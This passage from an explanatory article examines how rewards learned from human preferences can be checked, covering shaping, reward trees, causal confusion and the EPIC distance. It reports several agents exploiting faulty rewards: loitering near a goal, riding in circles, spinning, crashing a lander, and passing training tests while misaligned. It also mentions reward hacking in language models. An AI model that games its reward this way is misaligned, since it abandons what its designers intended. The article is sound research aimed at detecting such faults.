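| Weight near the goal | 0.067 | −0.15 |
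| Weight elsewhere | 0.2 | −0.09 |
| Return for going to the goal | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Return for loitering | 2.0 | −2.7 |

In both columns, the weight near the goal is lower than the weight elsewhere, because most of the recorded steps near the goal belong to the loiterer. But the reward is consistent with the one label it came from only when the weights are negative. So when episodes vary in length, the choice of sign affects which behaviour the reward favours, and a reader should ask who made that choice and why.

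### Different rewards, same best behaviour

Engineers often use *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent that would otherwise take a long time to find the goal. This can go wrong in much the same way as the loitering example. Klassen (2016) recounts a case from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

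The slides reduce the problem to a row of positions leading to a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each move except the one that reaches the goal, which earns 100. Suppose an engineer adds a bonus of 3 points for each of the other moves towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point every time it goes forward and back. With no time limit, it can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

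The remedy is to take the bonus back whenever the agent retreats. A move back then costs 4, and going forward and back costs 2 in total, exactly as it did before the engineer added anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move:

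$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $a$ is the action and $s'$ is the next state. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less.

The best policy survives because the additions cancel. The agent receives each state's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, so over $n$ steps only the two ends remain:

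$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, this comes to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In an endless task with $\gamma$ below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the result is the same.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Ng and colleagues proved that any other change may make the best policy worse unless something more is known about the environment.

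Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a constant offset can be a special case of shaping. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and every state has a potential of 100, each step's reward changes by $0.99 \times 100 - 100 = -1$. Subtracting 1 everywhere therefore doesn't change which behaviour the reward favours in a task that never ends. In a task that can end, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the last step would have to lose 100 instead of 1. The loitering example has no such penalty for finishing, so the subtraction changes which behaviour the reward favours.

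Discounting alone does not stop the loitering. With the original weights, the agent would choose the goal only if $\gamma$ were below about 0.2, and 0.99 is a common value.

Two trees with quite different weights may favour the same behaviour. A tree can also include shaping that rewards progress, but only if some of its features measure change, as several of the flight features do. For example, one tree that Bewley and colleagues learned for chasing another jet penalised moving away from it, although the oracle's reward had no such term. They thought this penalty might have helped the agent learn.

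However, a region cannot copy a potential exactly, because it gives the same reward for a small move as for a large one. Suppose a tree gives +3 for any step closer to the goal and −3 for any step further away. An agent could move forward 10 metres in ten steps, jump back 10 metres in one, and gain 27 each time it repeats the cycle. Equal and opposite weights therefore don't prove that the circling problem is gone. The reader also has to check how far the agent can move in one step.

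### What preferences can pin down

Skalse and colleagues found that, if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, how much a researcher can learn about a reward from unlimited labels depends on what people compare.

If they compare clips of every length, the labels determine the reward completely for every move that can occur. The proof compares a single step with an empty clip, whose return is zero. If people prefer the step with probability $p$, then its reward is

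$$r = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the loitering example, people would prefer one step near the goal to nothing 69% of the time under the original weights and 45% under the reduced ones. This preference could be measured by asking people to compare a clip with the same clip one step longer, since they can't sensibly compare a clip with nothing.

If people compare only whole trajectories from the start, their labels don't determine whether the reward includes shaping from a potential that is equal at all the starting states, because such shaping changes every return by the same amount. Comparisons of shorter clips can reveal it, since the clips begin and end in different states.

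A judge who never makes a mistake can provide less information than one who sometimes does. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people disagree more often about trajectories with similar returns, so the rate of disagreement measures the gap in return. A perfect judge reveals only which trajectory is better. In some environments, these comparisons determine the reward up to its scale, but in others they allow any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zeros at zero.

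Such a change can alter which behaviour the reward favours. If the weight near the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.05, the three regions stay in the same order, but going to the goal now earns 1.15 and loitering earns 0.75. A perfect judge could tell these two rewards apart only by comparing many steps near the goal with few at the goal. Bewley and colleagues used perfect oracle labels in their main experiments, so correctly ordered weights in those trees are weaker evidence than correct ratios would be.

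Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are limited and that people do not follow the model exactly. They also leave open what happens when clips have a minimum and maximum length, as they usually do in practice. No amount of data determines the reward for situations the agent can never reach in the training environment. A region bounded by one threshold may extend far into those situations, where its weight applies only because of the region's shape and no label supports it. This matters if the agent is later used in a different environment.

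Grouping situations into regions adds another limit, because every situation in a region gets the same reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies a similar problem in rewards for language models. In one example with three answers, two thirds of the labels favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. This can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent, because people rank the answers differently.

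If the reward gives the first and third answers the same score, it predicts an even split where the real one is two to one. If it gives all three different scores, it still cannot match the labels. That would require a gap of 0.69 between each answer and the next, or 2.08 around the whole circle, but the gaps between any three numbers add up to zero around a circle. In experiments with synthetic data and three real preference datasets, an intermediate level of detail often fitted best. If a reward tree still gets labels wrong after growing many regions, the cause may therefore be disagreement between people, which more cuts cannot resolve.

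### Rewriting a reward so that it is easier to read

If many rewards favour the same behaviour, a reader may as well look at the simplest. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for it automatically. They treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by shaping, then look for the equivalent reward with the lowest cost:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \,\sim\, r} J(\hat r)$$

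The cost $J$ is a rough measure of how hard the reward is to read. It can be the average size of the rewards, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere, or the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth rewards. The program adjusts only the potential, so it can work on any reward, including a neural network whose internal workings are unknown.

They first tested this on a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal in one corner. Adding shaping, either random or based on the distance to the goal, made the picture of the rewards hard to understand, but the program recovered something close to the original each time.

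The method was less successful with rewards learned from preferences. On the grid, the rewritten rewards still looked very noisy, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. In a second task, where a car has to climb a hill, the rewritten rewards were clearly simpler, but some noise remained. The program had produced clean results on this task from shaped versions of the true reward, so Jenner and Gleave concluded that the leftover noise was probably an error in the learned reward. The method can therefore help researchers check a reward as well as read it, because it can separate harmless complications from real faults. Researchers can also measure the distance between two rewards while ignoring shaping, but that requires a true reward to compare with.

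The method is not well suited to weighted regions, because a rewritten reward generally depends on both the current state and the next one. Rewriting a reward tree would therefore usually destroy its simple list of weights. In principle, the method could instead be used to search for a reward that is equivalent to a neural network's but has only a few regions. Jenner and Gleave mention a reward with two values in two regions as an example of an easily read reward, but they did not test a cost function for finding regions.

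Bewley and colleagues describe pruning a tree as the same kind of simplification. The comparison is loose because merging two regions changes the reward itself and may change the best behaviour.

Even when a simplified reward is exactly equivalent to the original, an agent trained on the original may behave differently from what the simplified version suggests. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, but it can make that policy much easier or harder to find, and training in practice often stops before reaching it.

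## What faults has reading a reward brought to light?

Researchers reading reward trees have found that one rewarded a car for facing away from its goal and another rewarded a spacecraft for reaching the ground at any speed. They had built these rewards themselves, so what they already knew may have helped them find the faults.

### A car that faced away from its goal

In RoboCar, a task that Bewley and Lecue built, a simulated car always starts in the same place, facing right. It has 200 steps to get past four obstacles to a goal that appears somewhere new each time. The researchers trained an agent on a hand-written reward and kept its 1,000 training drives. In an online survey, 62 people then each compared ten pairs of these drives, and the researchers learned a reward tree from the 620 labels. Agents trained on the tree sometimes drove to the goal. At other times they did not head for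 it and only stayed close to the line straight ahead of the starting position.

The tree shows why. Leaving out one minor cut, its regions are:

- within 1.16 units of the goal: the highest weight
- otherwise, within 5.84 units of the goal: a smaller positive weight
- otherwise, more than about 1.65 units to either side of the starting line: negative
- otherwise, facing more than about 124 degrees away from the goal: positive
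- anywhere else: negative

The first two regions make sense. The third results from the car's starting position. A car that starts facing right can more easily reach goals on the right, so most of the successful drives went straight ahead and rarely left a narrow corridor. This is a case of causal confusion, because staying in the corridor accompanied success without causing it.

The reward for facing away from the goal has a less obvious origin. Many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and spent a long time stuck against an obstacle, still facing the goal. Even sharing therefore gives facing away the larger weight. Suppose a good drive has a share of 1 per step and spends 20 steps far from the goal facing away and 10 steps far from it facing towards it. A bad drive has a share of 0 per step and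 spends all 200 steps stuck far from the goal, facing it. The weight for facing away is then 1, and the weight for facing the goal from far off is $10/210 \approx 0.05$.

A region for touching an obstacle would have separated these drives more sensibly. The tree could have tested for contact but didn't, and Bewley and Lecue are not sure why. They suggest that people may have penalised collisions inconsistently. They also could not explain the minor cut, and attributed it to chance.

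Bewley and Lecue compared how long two drives from late in training spent in each region of the reward. Both ranked in the top 10% by learned return, but only one reached the goal. The other stayed in a single region throughout, going straight ahead with the goal behind it.

But the unbalanced recordings cannot be the whole explanation. When an oracle labelled pairs from the same recordings, agents trained on the resulting tree did as well as the original agent. The oracle's labels never contradicted each other, and it also judged better pairs, because the program chose new ones as labels came in. The survey used random pairs throughout, and Bewley and Lecue think this probably hurt the result.

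### The same fault in neural networks

Causal confusion occurs in neural-network rewards as well as in trees. Tien and colleagues found it in three robot tasks, including one in which a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The learned reward for scratching agreed with 92.8% of the held-back labels, but agents trained on it succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% for agents trained on the true reward, because they turned the last section of the robot's arm in circles near the itch.

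They also worked out why their reaching robot had learned to spin. In the recordings, fast movement went with slightly higher reward, so the network gave a small bonus for speed. The trained robot could spin much faster than anything in the recordings, so the small bonus became large. A reward tree would limit this fault, because every speed above its highest threshold gets the same weight. It would not prevent the other error, in which the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head, because a region that begins at the mouth can extend as far back as the robot can reach.

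Better data did not reliably help. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy on held-back labels trained worse agents than others with 98.5%. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal in the reaching task. When the feeding reward had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. Someone who checks a reward tree should therefore read the list of available features as well as the tests that use them, because no test can refer to a feature missing from the list. The scratching reward improved sharply once its inputs included a ready-made feature for whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

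In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a fault of this kind. A robot arm had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and in the training recordings the larger cube was always red. The learned reward agreed with 98% of held-back labels from similar recordings, but with only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. For a reward learned from camera images, agreement fell to 17%, so it usually preferred the wrong cube.

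The proposed remedy is to ask for a reason with each label, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the network uses to represent trajectories. Training then pushes the network to predict each preference from differences along that direction. With colours swapped, accuracy on the picking task rose to 82%. Part of the gain came from training on a second task, in which the larger cube was blue, but that alone gave 60%. A program supplied both the labels and the reasons, and people's reasons may be less tidy.

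Another approach is to choose better comparisons. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks with misleading clues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples whenever it moves. If the recorded agents stop only at the goal, still water looks like success, and a learned reward may favour standing still anywhere. Their method picks the recording that should reduce the network's uncertainty most, then uses labels to place it in a complete ranking. In a task with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, mainly because the agent learned the wrong goal in fewer runs. The statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five runs.

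Both remedies try to prevent the fault rather than find it, and both papers used neural networks that nobody could read. The faults they planted would suit a test of readable rewards, because the researchers already know what the faults are.

### Regions larger than the goal

Bewley and Lecue built FoodLava, a maze 10 units wide and 10 high. The lava is on the left and the food is in the top right corner, where both coordinates are at least 8. The built-in reward is 1 per step on the food, −1 per step in the lava and 0 elsewhere.

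The researchers found much the same fault in three different trees for this maze. In the first, built from an oracle's labels on fixed recordings, a high-weight region extended too far down, and some agents stopped just below the food. In the second, built from the survey of 62 people, one positive region covered the entire upper third of the maze, so agents got through most of the maze but had no reason to go on to the food. In the third, built from one person's labels while the agent trained, the best region again extended past the edges of the food.

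Bewley and Lecue suspect causal confusion in the survey tree. Most recorded agents that reached the upper third went on to the food, so sharing the credit evenly could not separate the two as causes of the good label. The people surveyed had also ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and their ranking matched the results. The rewards worked for the landing and pole-balancing tasks but not for FoodLava and RoboCar.

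The labels themselves can cause a similar error if people prefer a clip because of where it is heading. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to a goal can then ruin the agent's performance. Suppose an agent earns 20 at a goal, must first pass through a state with a reward of −1, and waits about 100 steps after each visit before it can try again. The round trip earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, the round trip appears to earn about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. An agent trained on this reward stays there and actually receives −1 per step.

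A positive weight on the way to the food is less harmful in FoodLava, because an agent that reaches the food can stay there until the episode ends. Such a weight would do little harm as long as the food had its own region with a higher weight. The survey tree did not separate the food from the way to it, but one more cut could have done so.

### A lander that ignored its speed

In LunarLander, a standard test task, the agent must land a spacecraft gently on a pad. When Bewley and Lecue trained an agent on this task, one of them was the only person who labeled its flights. The learned reward kept changing for the first 100 flights and then stayed fixed for another 100. Soon after it stopped changing, the agent's return under the built-in reward began to fall.

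The regions explained the fall. The tree gave a high weight to being close to the ground, whatever the speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed. Early in training, height alone may have separated the better flights from the worse ones. Speed mattered once the agent reached the ground regularly, but by then the person could no longer correct the reward.

For a second run, the researchers spread the same number of labels, about 600, over 190 flights instead of 100. The new tree had a positive weight for descending slowly and a negative one for falling faster than 0.55 units, and the agent learned to slow down as it approached the ground. In FoodLava, they likewise spread the labels over 300 episodes instead of 100, and the best region shrank until it no longer extended beyond the food. In both tasks, the agent then performed almost as well as one trained on the built-in reward.

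This is weaker evidence for the repair than it looks, because each task had only one run before the change and one after it, and the person giving the labels knew what had gone wrong the first time. In LunarLander, only 10 flights remained after the reward stopped changing, so a later decline had little time to appear. The better regions are stronger evidence than the better scores, since a shorter final phase cannot explain why the tree now tested for speed.

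### A jet with no ideal distance

The most detailed inspection concerns the task of chasing another jet. Bewley and colleagues took the best of their ten trees for this task, which had 17 regions, and compared it with the oracle's reward:

$$r = -\left(|d - 20| + 10\,e + 5\,\rho + p\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $e$ is the angle between the agent's heading and the other jet, and $\rho$ is the agent's roll angle. The penalty $p$ is 100 below an altitude of 50 and 0 otherwise. Labels came from this formula because collecting enough of them from real pilots would have been expensive and hard to organise, as Bewley and colleagues explain in their later paper.

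The tree had a threshold at exactly 50, the altitude limit, with a low weight below it, and agents broke the limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It handled distance much less well. The ideal distance is 20, but the lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so below that the tree could not use distance to distinguish an ideal gap from a collision, although the oracle's reward is 20 points per step lower at a distance of 0 than at 20. The researchers suggest that too few labels compared flights that differed in this way.

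One region was based on a single step from the eighth-best flight of the 200, taken when the jets were more than 73 units apart. Because each flight's credit was shared evenly among its steps, this poor moment received a high weight. Another region mixed good steps with some very bad ones, and the researchers thought another altitude test might separate them. If so, the tree did not apply its altitude limit everywhere.

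The researchers could also trace a weight back to the labels. The region for flying too low contained 30 steps from four flights. Forty-nine labels compared one of these flights with a flight through the neighbouring region above the limit, and in every case the oracle preferred the flight that had stayed out of the low region. This makes the low weight easy to justify, although the labels are much weaker evidence than they would be if they covered 49 different flights through the low region.

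None of these faults did visible damage. An agent using this tree scored slightly higher under the oracle's formula than one using the formula itself. The tree also tested features that the formula ignores. The researchers took this as a sign of some causal confusion, but one of these tests produced the penalty for moving away, which may have helped the agent learn. Reading regions can therefore raise false alarms, as Michaud and colleagues found with saliency maps.

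### A fault that performance did not reveal

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Kalra and Brown wanted the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart to stay within 2.4 units of the centre of its track. Their labelling program gave each recording one point for every step that met both conditions and labelled the recording with more points as better. The recordings came from an agent that moved the cart at random, and the pole nearly always fell long before the cart went too far. The labels therefore contained almost no information about the limit on the cart's position.

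The learned reward was a soft tree with three tests and four leaves. It had only two inputs, the pole's angle and the cart's position, so the researchers could draw each test as a coloured map. The maps showed that the tests depended mostly on the angle. Small angles led to a reward of 1, and no boundary kept the cart within its limits.

Agents trained on this reward still did very well, because a cart that starts in the middle and balances its pole rarely leaves the permitted stretch of track. Kalra and Brown use the term *silent misalignment* for a wrong reward that still yields good behaviour in the training setup, so that performance does not reveal the fault. They then repeated the training with the cart starting at the edge of the permitted stretch. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, that met both conditions.

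| Reward used for training | Start in the middle | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, averaged over its leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Soft tree, most probable leaf only | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

Even the true reward falls short of 200 at the edge, perhaps because some starting positions are already outside the limit. The network learned from the same labels and failed in much the same way, but nobody could have seen this by inspecting the network.

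This case is the best argument for reading a reward, because watching the agent in its usual conditions would never have exposed the problem. The problem was also easy to spot, since the reader had only two inputs to check and could hardly miss that one was barely used. A missing condition would be much harder to notice among the 30 features of the flying tasks.

### What the inspectors already knew

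People can check a tree built from fixed recordings before any agent trains on it. In most of these cases, though, the researchers examined the regions to explain behaviour they had already seen.

| Task | Source of labels | What the researchers knew before they reported the fault |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCar | 62 people | Agents often ignored the goal |
| FoodLava, fixed recordings | Oracle; 62 people | Agents had trained, and those trained on the survey's reward had failed |
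| FoodLava and LunarLander, labels during training | One of the researchers | The agent's return had fallen |
| Chase | Oracle | The agent had trained and flown well |
| CartPole | Program | The recordings hardly covered the second condition |

The CartPole fault was the only one that could be found without having seen an agent misbehave. Kalra and Brown describe reward trees as a kind of "alignment debugger" that reveals such faults without any reinforcement learning, and they make a similar claim for two Atari games. The claim is true of CartPole in the sense that the maps alone show the fault. But the researchers already knew where to look without the tree, since they had chosen the recordings, knew they were biased and designed the second starting position to expose the result.

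The inspectors also knew the true reward every time, because they had written it themselves or taken it from a standard task. Even the survey rewards, meant to capture what 62 people wanted, were judged against the tasks' built-in rewards. None of the checks was blind. The researchers did not give their trees to outsiders, or mix faulty trees with sound ones to see whether a reader could tell them apart. The papers therefore do not estimate how many faults a reader would miss, or how often a reader would object to a harmless region.

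Finding some of the faults probably didn't require this inside knowledge. Anyone who knows that the car should reach its goal can see that a reward for facing away from it is suspicious. A region based on a single step is just as easy to spot if the tree lists the number of steps in each region. The missing tests for landing speed and track position are harder to notice because the reader has to think of a condition that isn't in the tree.

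Wrong thresholds are the hardest faults to judge without the true reward. A pilot might doubt that 43.3 is the right distance, but could not learn from the tree that the right distance is 20. Correct thresholds are also hard to recognise without the true reward. In one FoodLava run with an oracle, the best region began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically. Bewley and Lecue could tell that this was almost exactly right because they had put the edge of the food at 8.

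## What would a full check involve?

Researchers have no standard procedure for checking a reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for one in the literature on self-driving cars and found only eight sanity checks, which Knox and colleagues had applied by hand. Those checks suit rewards that people write, but Knox and colleagues suggest that they could also partly evaluate learned ones. For a reward made of regions, they become these questions:

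| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a region reward a way of behaving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, instead of a result? |
| Preference order | Is there a pair of trajectories that everyone would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way? |
| Risk tolerance | How often could the agent fail before the reward favours doing nothing? |
| Loopholes | Does a trained agent misbehave in a way that raises its return? |
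| Missing attributes | Which results matter but have no feature? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two features measure the same thing, so that its effect is scattered over several regions? |
| Trial and error | Did someone keep adjusting the reward until one particular agent behaved well? |
| Incomplete description | Do the notes state what ends an episode, how long a step lasts and how much later rewards count? |

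A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. Both kinds of failure are common. Of the 19 publications that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 rewarded ways of driving. Only one of the ten they studied most closely described its task completely.

A full check should also cover the recordings and labels the reward was learned from. It can have seven steps, the first three of which don't need a trained agent.

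### Step 1: the features

A feature may not measure what its name suggests. Knox and colleagues consider a natural measure of progress for a self-driving taxi, the share of the route it has completed. One taxi service always drops its passengers halfway, while another cancels half its trips before they start and completes the rest. Both average 50% progress, but they would much rather use the second. A checker can test any feature this way, by looking for two cases that get the same score but that people would rank differently.

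Finding missing features is harder. The checker should write down everything that matters in the task before looking at the list of features, because seeing that list first may lead them to assume it is complete. For driving, Knox and colleagues name progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone else. The checker then compares their own list with the features, and the features with the tests in the tree, since the tree may not test every feature. These comparisons can't prove that the checker's own list was complete.

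### Step 2: the boundaries and the weights

Next, the checker looks at each region to see whether its edges are in sensible places and whether better situations have higher weights. This can take only minutes to catch a bonus for facing away from the goal. It can't confirm that a plausible threshold is correct, and weights in the right order may still favour loitering.

*Verification and Learning Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) turns this kind of inspection into a test that a reward can pass or fail. In its example, a car learns from recordings of a driver who always stops for a pedestrian walking two dogs. At least four rewards fit these recordings: one ignores dogs, and the others reward stopping for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, even a plastic bag. The driver meant the car to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but a car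 trained to stop for pedestrians with dogs might not stop for a dog on its own.

To find out which reward the program learned, a person picks a situation and asks for an explanation of the reward there. The program gives the reward and scores how much each feature contributes to it. If the dogs contribute almost nothing, the person rejects the explanation. The program then shows explanations from other rewards that fit the recordings, and the person chooses the closest one. The program refits the reward to the recordings and the new answers, and the process repeats until the person accepts every explanation.

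For neural networks, the contribution scores come from post hoc methods such as saliency maps, which can be misleading. For a reward tree, the explanation is the list of tests that led to the region, and it is exact. A tree with 20 regions has only 20 possible answers. But accepting the weight in one situation doesn't justify it across the whole region. In FoodLava, a region that covered both the food and the way to it would pass if the checker asked only about the food. The checker should ask about several situations per region, including some near its edges and some that don't appear in any recording.

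### Step 3: the data behind each region

A weight may come from thousands of steps or from one. Bewley and Lecue give each weight a variance, which is the spread inside the region divided by the number of recorded steps there:

$$\sigma_l^2 = \frac{S_l}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

In the earlier example with three trajectories, "near" has a weight of 0.875 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and "far" has a weight of 0.364 with a standard deviation of 0.37. The larger standard deviation for "far" is a warning that the region mixes steps from good and bad trajectories.

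The variance can also mislead. The bridge region in the same example contains a single step, so its variance is 0, and the weight with the least data behind it looks like the most certain one in the tree. Counting steps isn't enough either, because every step of a trajectory is given an equal share of the trajectory's return. The 22 steps in "far" come from only three trajectories. The checker should count trajectories as well as steps, and how many different trajectories the labels compare them with.

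A weight can be wrong even when plenty of data supports it. For example, the RoboCar tree rewarded facing away from the goal because that pattern occurred in many drives.

### Step 4: the best-scoring behaviour

An agent is trained to maximise its return over a whole episode, so the checker also has to consider which behaviour gives the highest return. A computer can work this out exactly for a small grid, but usually not for a flight simulator. The checker can still compare a few simulator trajectories by hand, because a return is the time spent in each region multiplied by that region's weight, summed over the regions.

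This is enough for two of the sanity checks. The invented car reward gave −4 per step within 2 metres of another vehicle, otherwise +3 within 5 metres of the goal, and −1 anywhere else. Suppose a drive ends when the car reaches the goal, crashes, or has taken 60 steps.

| Drive | Steps near a vehicle | Steps near the goal | Steps elsewhere | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0 | 5 | 45 | −30 |
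| Crashes halfway | 2 | 0 | 23 | −31 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Stops just short of the goal | 0 | 15 | 45 | 0 |

The reward fails the preference-order check. People prefer a parked car to a crashed one, but the crash scores 29 points more than parking and only 1 point less than a successful drive. The last row shows that the reward also favours loitering.

Changing the weight near other vehicles from −4 to −20 lowers the crash to −63, which is below the parked car. The risk-tolerance check then asks what share of trips, $p$, has to succeed for driving to be as good as staying parked:

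$$p \times (-30) + (1 - p) \times (-63) = -60$$
$$p = \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.09$$

The corrected reward still favours driving over parking if the car completes more than one trip in 11 and crashes on all the others. For it to favour parking once the car crashes more than once in 1,000 trips, the region that covers crashes would need a weight of about −15,000. But that region also includes near misses, so a car that spent a single step squeezing past a parked van would lose 15,000 points too. No single weight suits both crashes and near misses, so the tree needs a separate region for contact.

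Ordinary preference labels are unlikely to provide the right weight for the crash region. People will choose a parked car over a crashed one whether the right penalty for a crash is 100 points or 10,000. To find out which penalty is right, a researcher would have to ask about gambles, such as whether a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips is better than no car.

Finding the best-scoring behaviour checks only the top of the ranking. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who likes place A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent following this reward correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C, the person's last choice. A full check therefore repeats the calculation with the best outcome unavailable.

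### Step 5: new preferences

The usual test compares a learned reward with labels held back from its training data, but those labels can't cover the new behaviour that training on the reward produces. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where strong training leads to kinds of answers that were rare in the reward's training data.

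A better test would use new labels on the best-scoring trajectories from step 4 and on the behaviour of a trained agent. If the reward agrees with people on 100 out of 100 randomly chosen pairs, it is probably wrong about fewer than 3% of such pairs, but this figure doesn't apply to other kinds of pairs.

Reward trees allow a more targeted test, in which the checker looks for two trajectories that spend the same time in every region but differ within one of them. The reward must score them equally, so if people clearly prefer one, the region is too coarse. This test could have revealed the missing distance threshold in the Chase tree.

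### Step 6: the distance to a reference reward

In benchmarks, and wherever an oracle supplied the labels, the checker can compare the learned reward with the true one. Subtracting one from the other is not much use, because the two can differ in scale and still produce the same behaviour, as when every reward is doubled. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes such harmless differences before comparing the rewards.

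The first stage removes shaping. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a move from state $s$ when the action and the next state are both random, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The adjusted reward for a move is then

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$$

If someone has shaped the reward with a potential, the potential cancels because it appears in the first term and again, with the opposite sign, in the averages.

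The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means a perfect correlation, and 1 means that the adjusted rewards are exact opposites.

For a tree that tests only the current state, the adjusted reward is the weight of the state the agent moves into, apart from a constant and a scale factor, so the distance depends only on how well the two sets of weights correlate. In the loitering example, the original weights were 1.0 at the goal, 0.8 near it and 0 elsewhere. Their distance from a reference reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere is 0.44 if 10% of the sampled moves end at the goal and 20% end near it. If 10% end at the goal but only 1% end near it, the distance falls to 0.13. The rewards haven't changed, but the second sample has fewer moves that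 end near the goal, where the two rewards differ.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to exploit this weakness. In a maze, it matched the true reward except at a false goal, hidden behind a wall, that was worth more than the real one. Agents trained on Mirage did badly, while agents trained on a reward learned from preferences did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. The table shows each reward's distance from the true one.

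| Sample of moves | Mirage | Learned from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 0.017 | 0.069 |
| Expert agent | 0.00005 | 0.100 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 | 0.057 |

Only the mixture identified the bad reward, because it often went round the wall and then strayed from the direct path to the goal.

A small distance does come with a guarantee. Suppose an agent follows the best policy for reward B when it should be following the best one for reward A. Gleave and colleagues prove that it loses at most

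$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma}\; D$$

in return. Here $\lVert R_A \rVert_2$ is the typical size of A's rewards, and $K$ is large if the best policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. The guarantee is loose. If A's rewards are always +1 or −1, no agent can lose more than $2/(1-\gamma)$, and the formula exceeds that as soon as the distance is above 1/8, even with the smallest possible $K$ of 1.

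In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's guarantee covers only perfectly trained agents. They propose measures that cover all policies but require knowing how the environment responds to actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC also evaluates a learned reward on moves outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

EPIC ignores constant shifts, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes. This is a further problem for reward trees. In the loitering example, subtracting 1 from every weight reverses the best behaviour, but the EPIC distance between the two versions is 0. The checker can avoid this by adding an "episode over" state whose reward stays at 0.

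A reference reward rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest that, without one, researchers could compare rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and put more trust in larger groups of similar rewards. This will work poorly if the rewards were all learned from the same biased recordings, as the tree and the neural network were in CartPole.

### Step 7: a trained agent in changed conditions

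Training an agent is usually the step that takes the most compute, and it is the only one that shows what an agent does. Bad behavior may come from the reward or from the training, and the reward may still be wrong even if the agent behaves well.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a 3 by 3 grid. If the agent always moves where it means to, the same path is best under both rewards, so watching it would suggest they are equivalent. If the floor is slippery, the best path under one of them uses another row to avoid a heavily penalised "cliff". The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

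The checker should change the starting positions, the obstacles and the reliability of the agent's actions. The earlier steps can help decide which changes to try first. In CartPole, for example, if the tree barely uses the cart's position, the checker has reason to start the cart at the edge of its track.

### What people meant by their labels

Even a perfect reading of the tree can't show what people had in mind when they compared the clips. Bewley and Lecue doubt that people simply add up rewards, and they call a more realistic model an important direction for future work.

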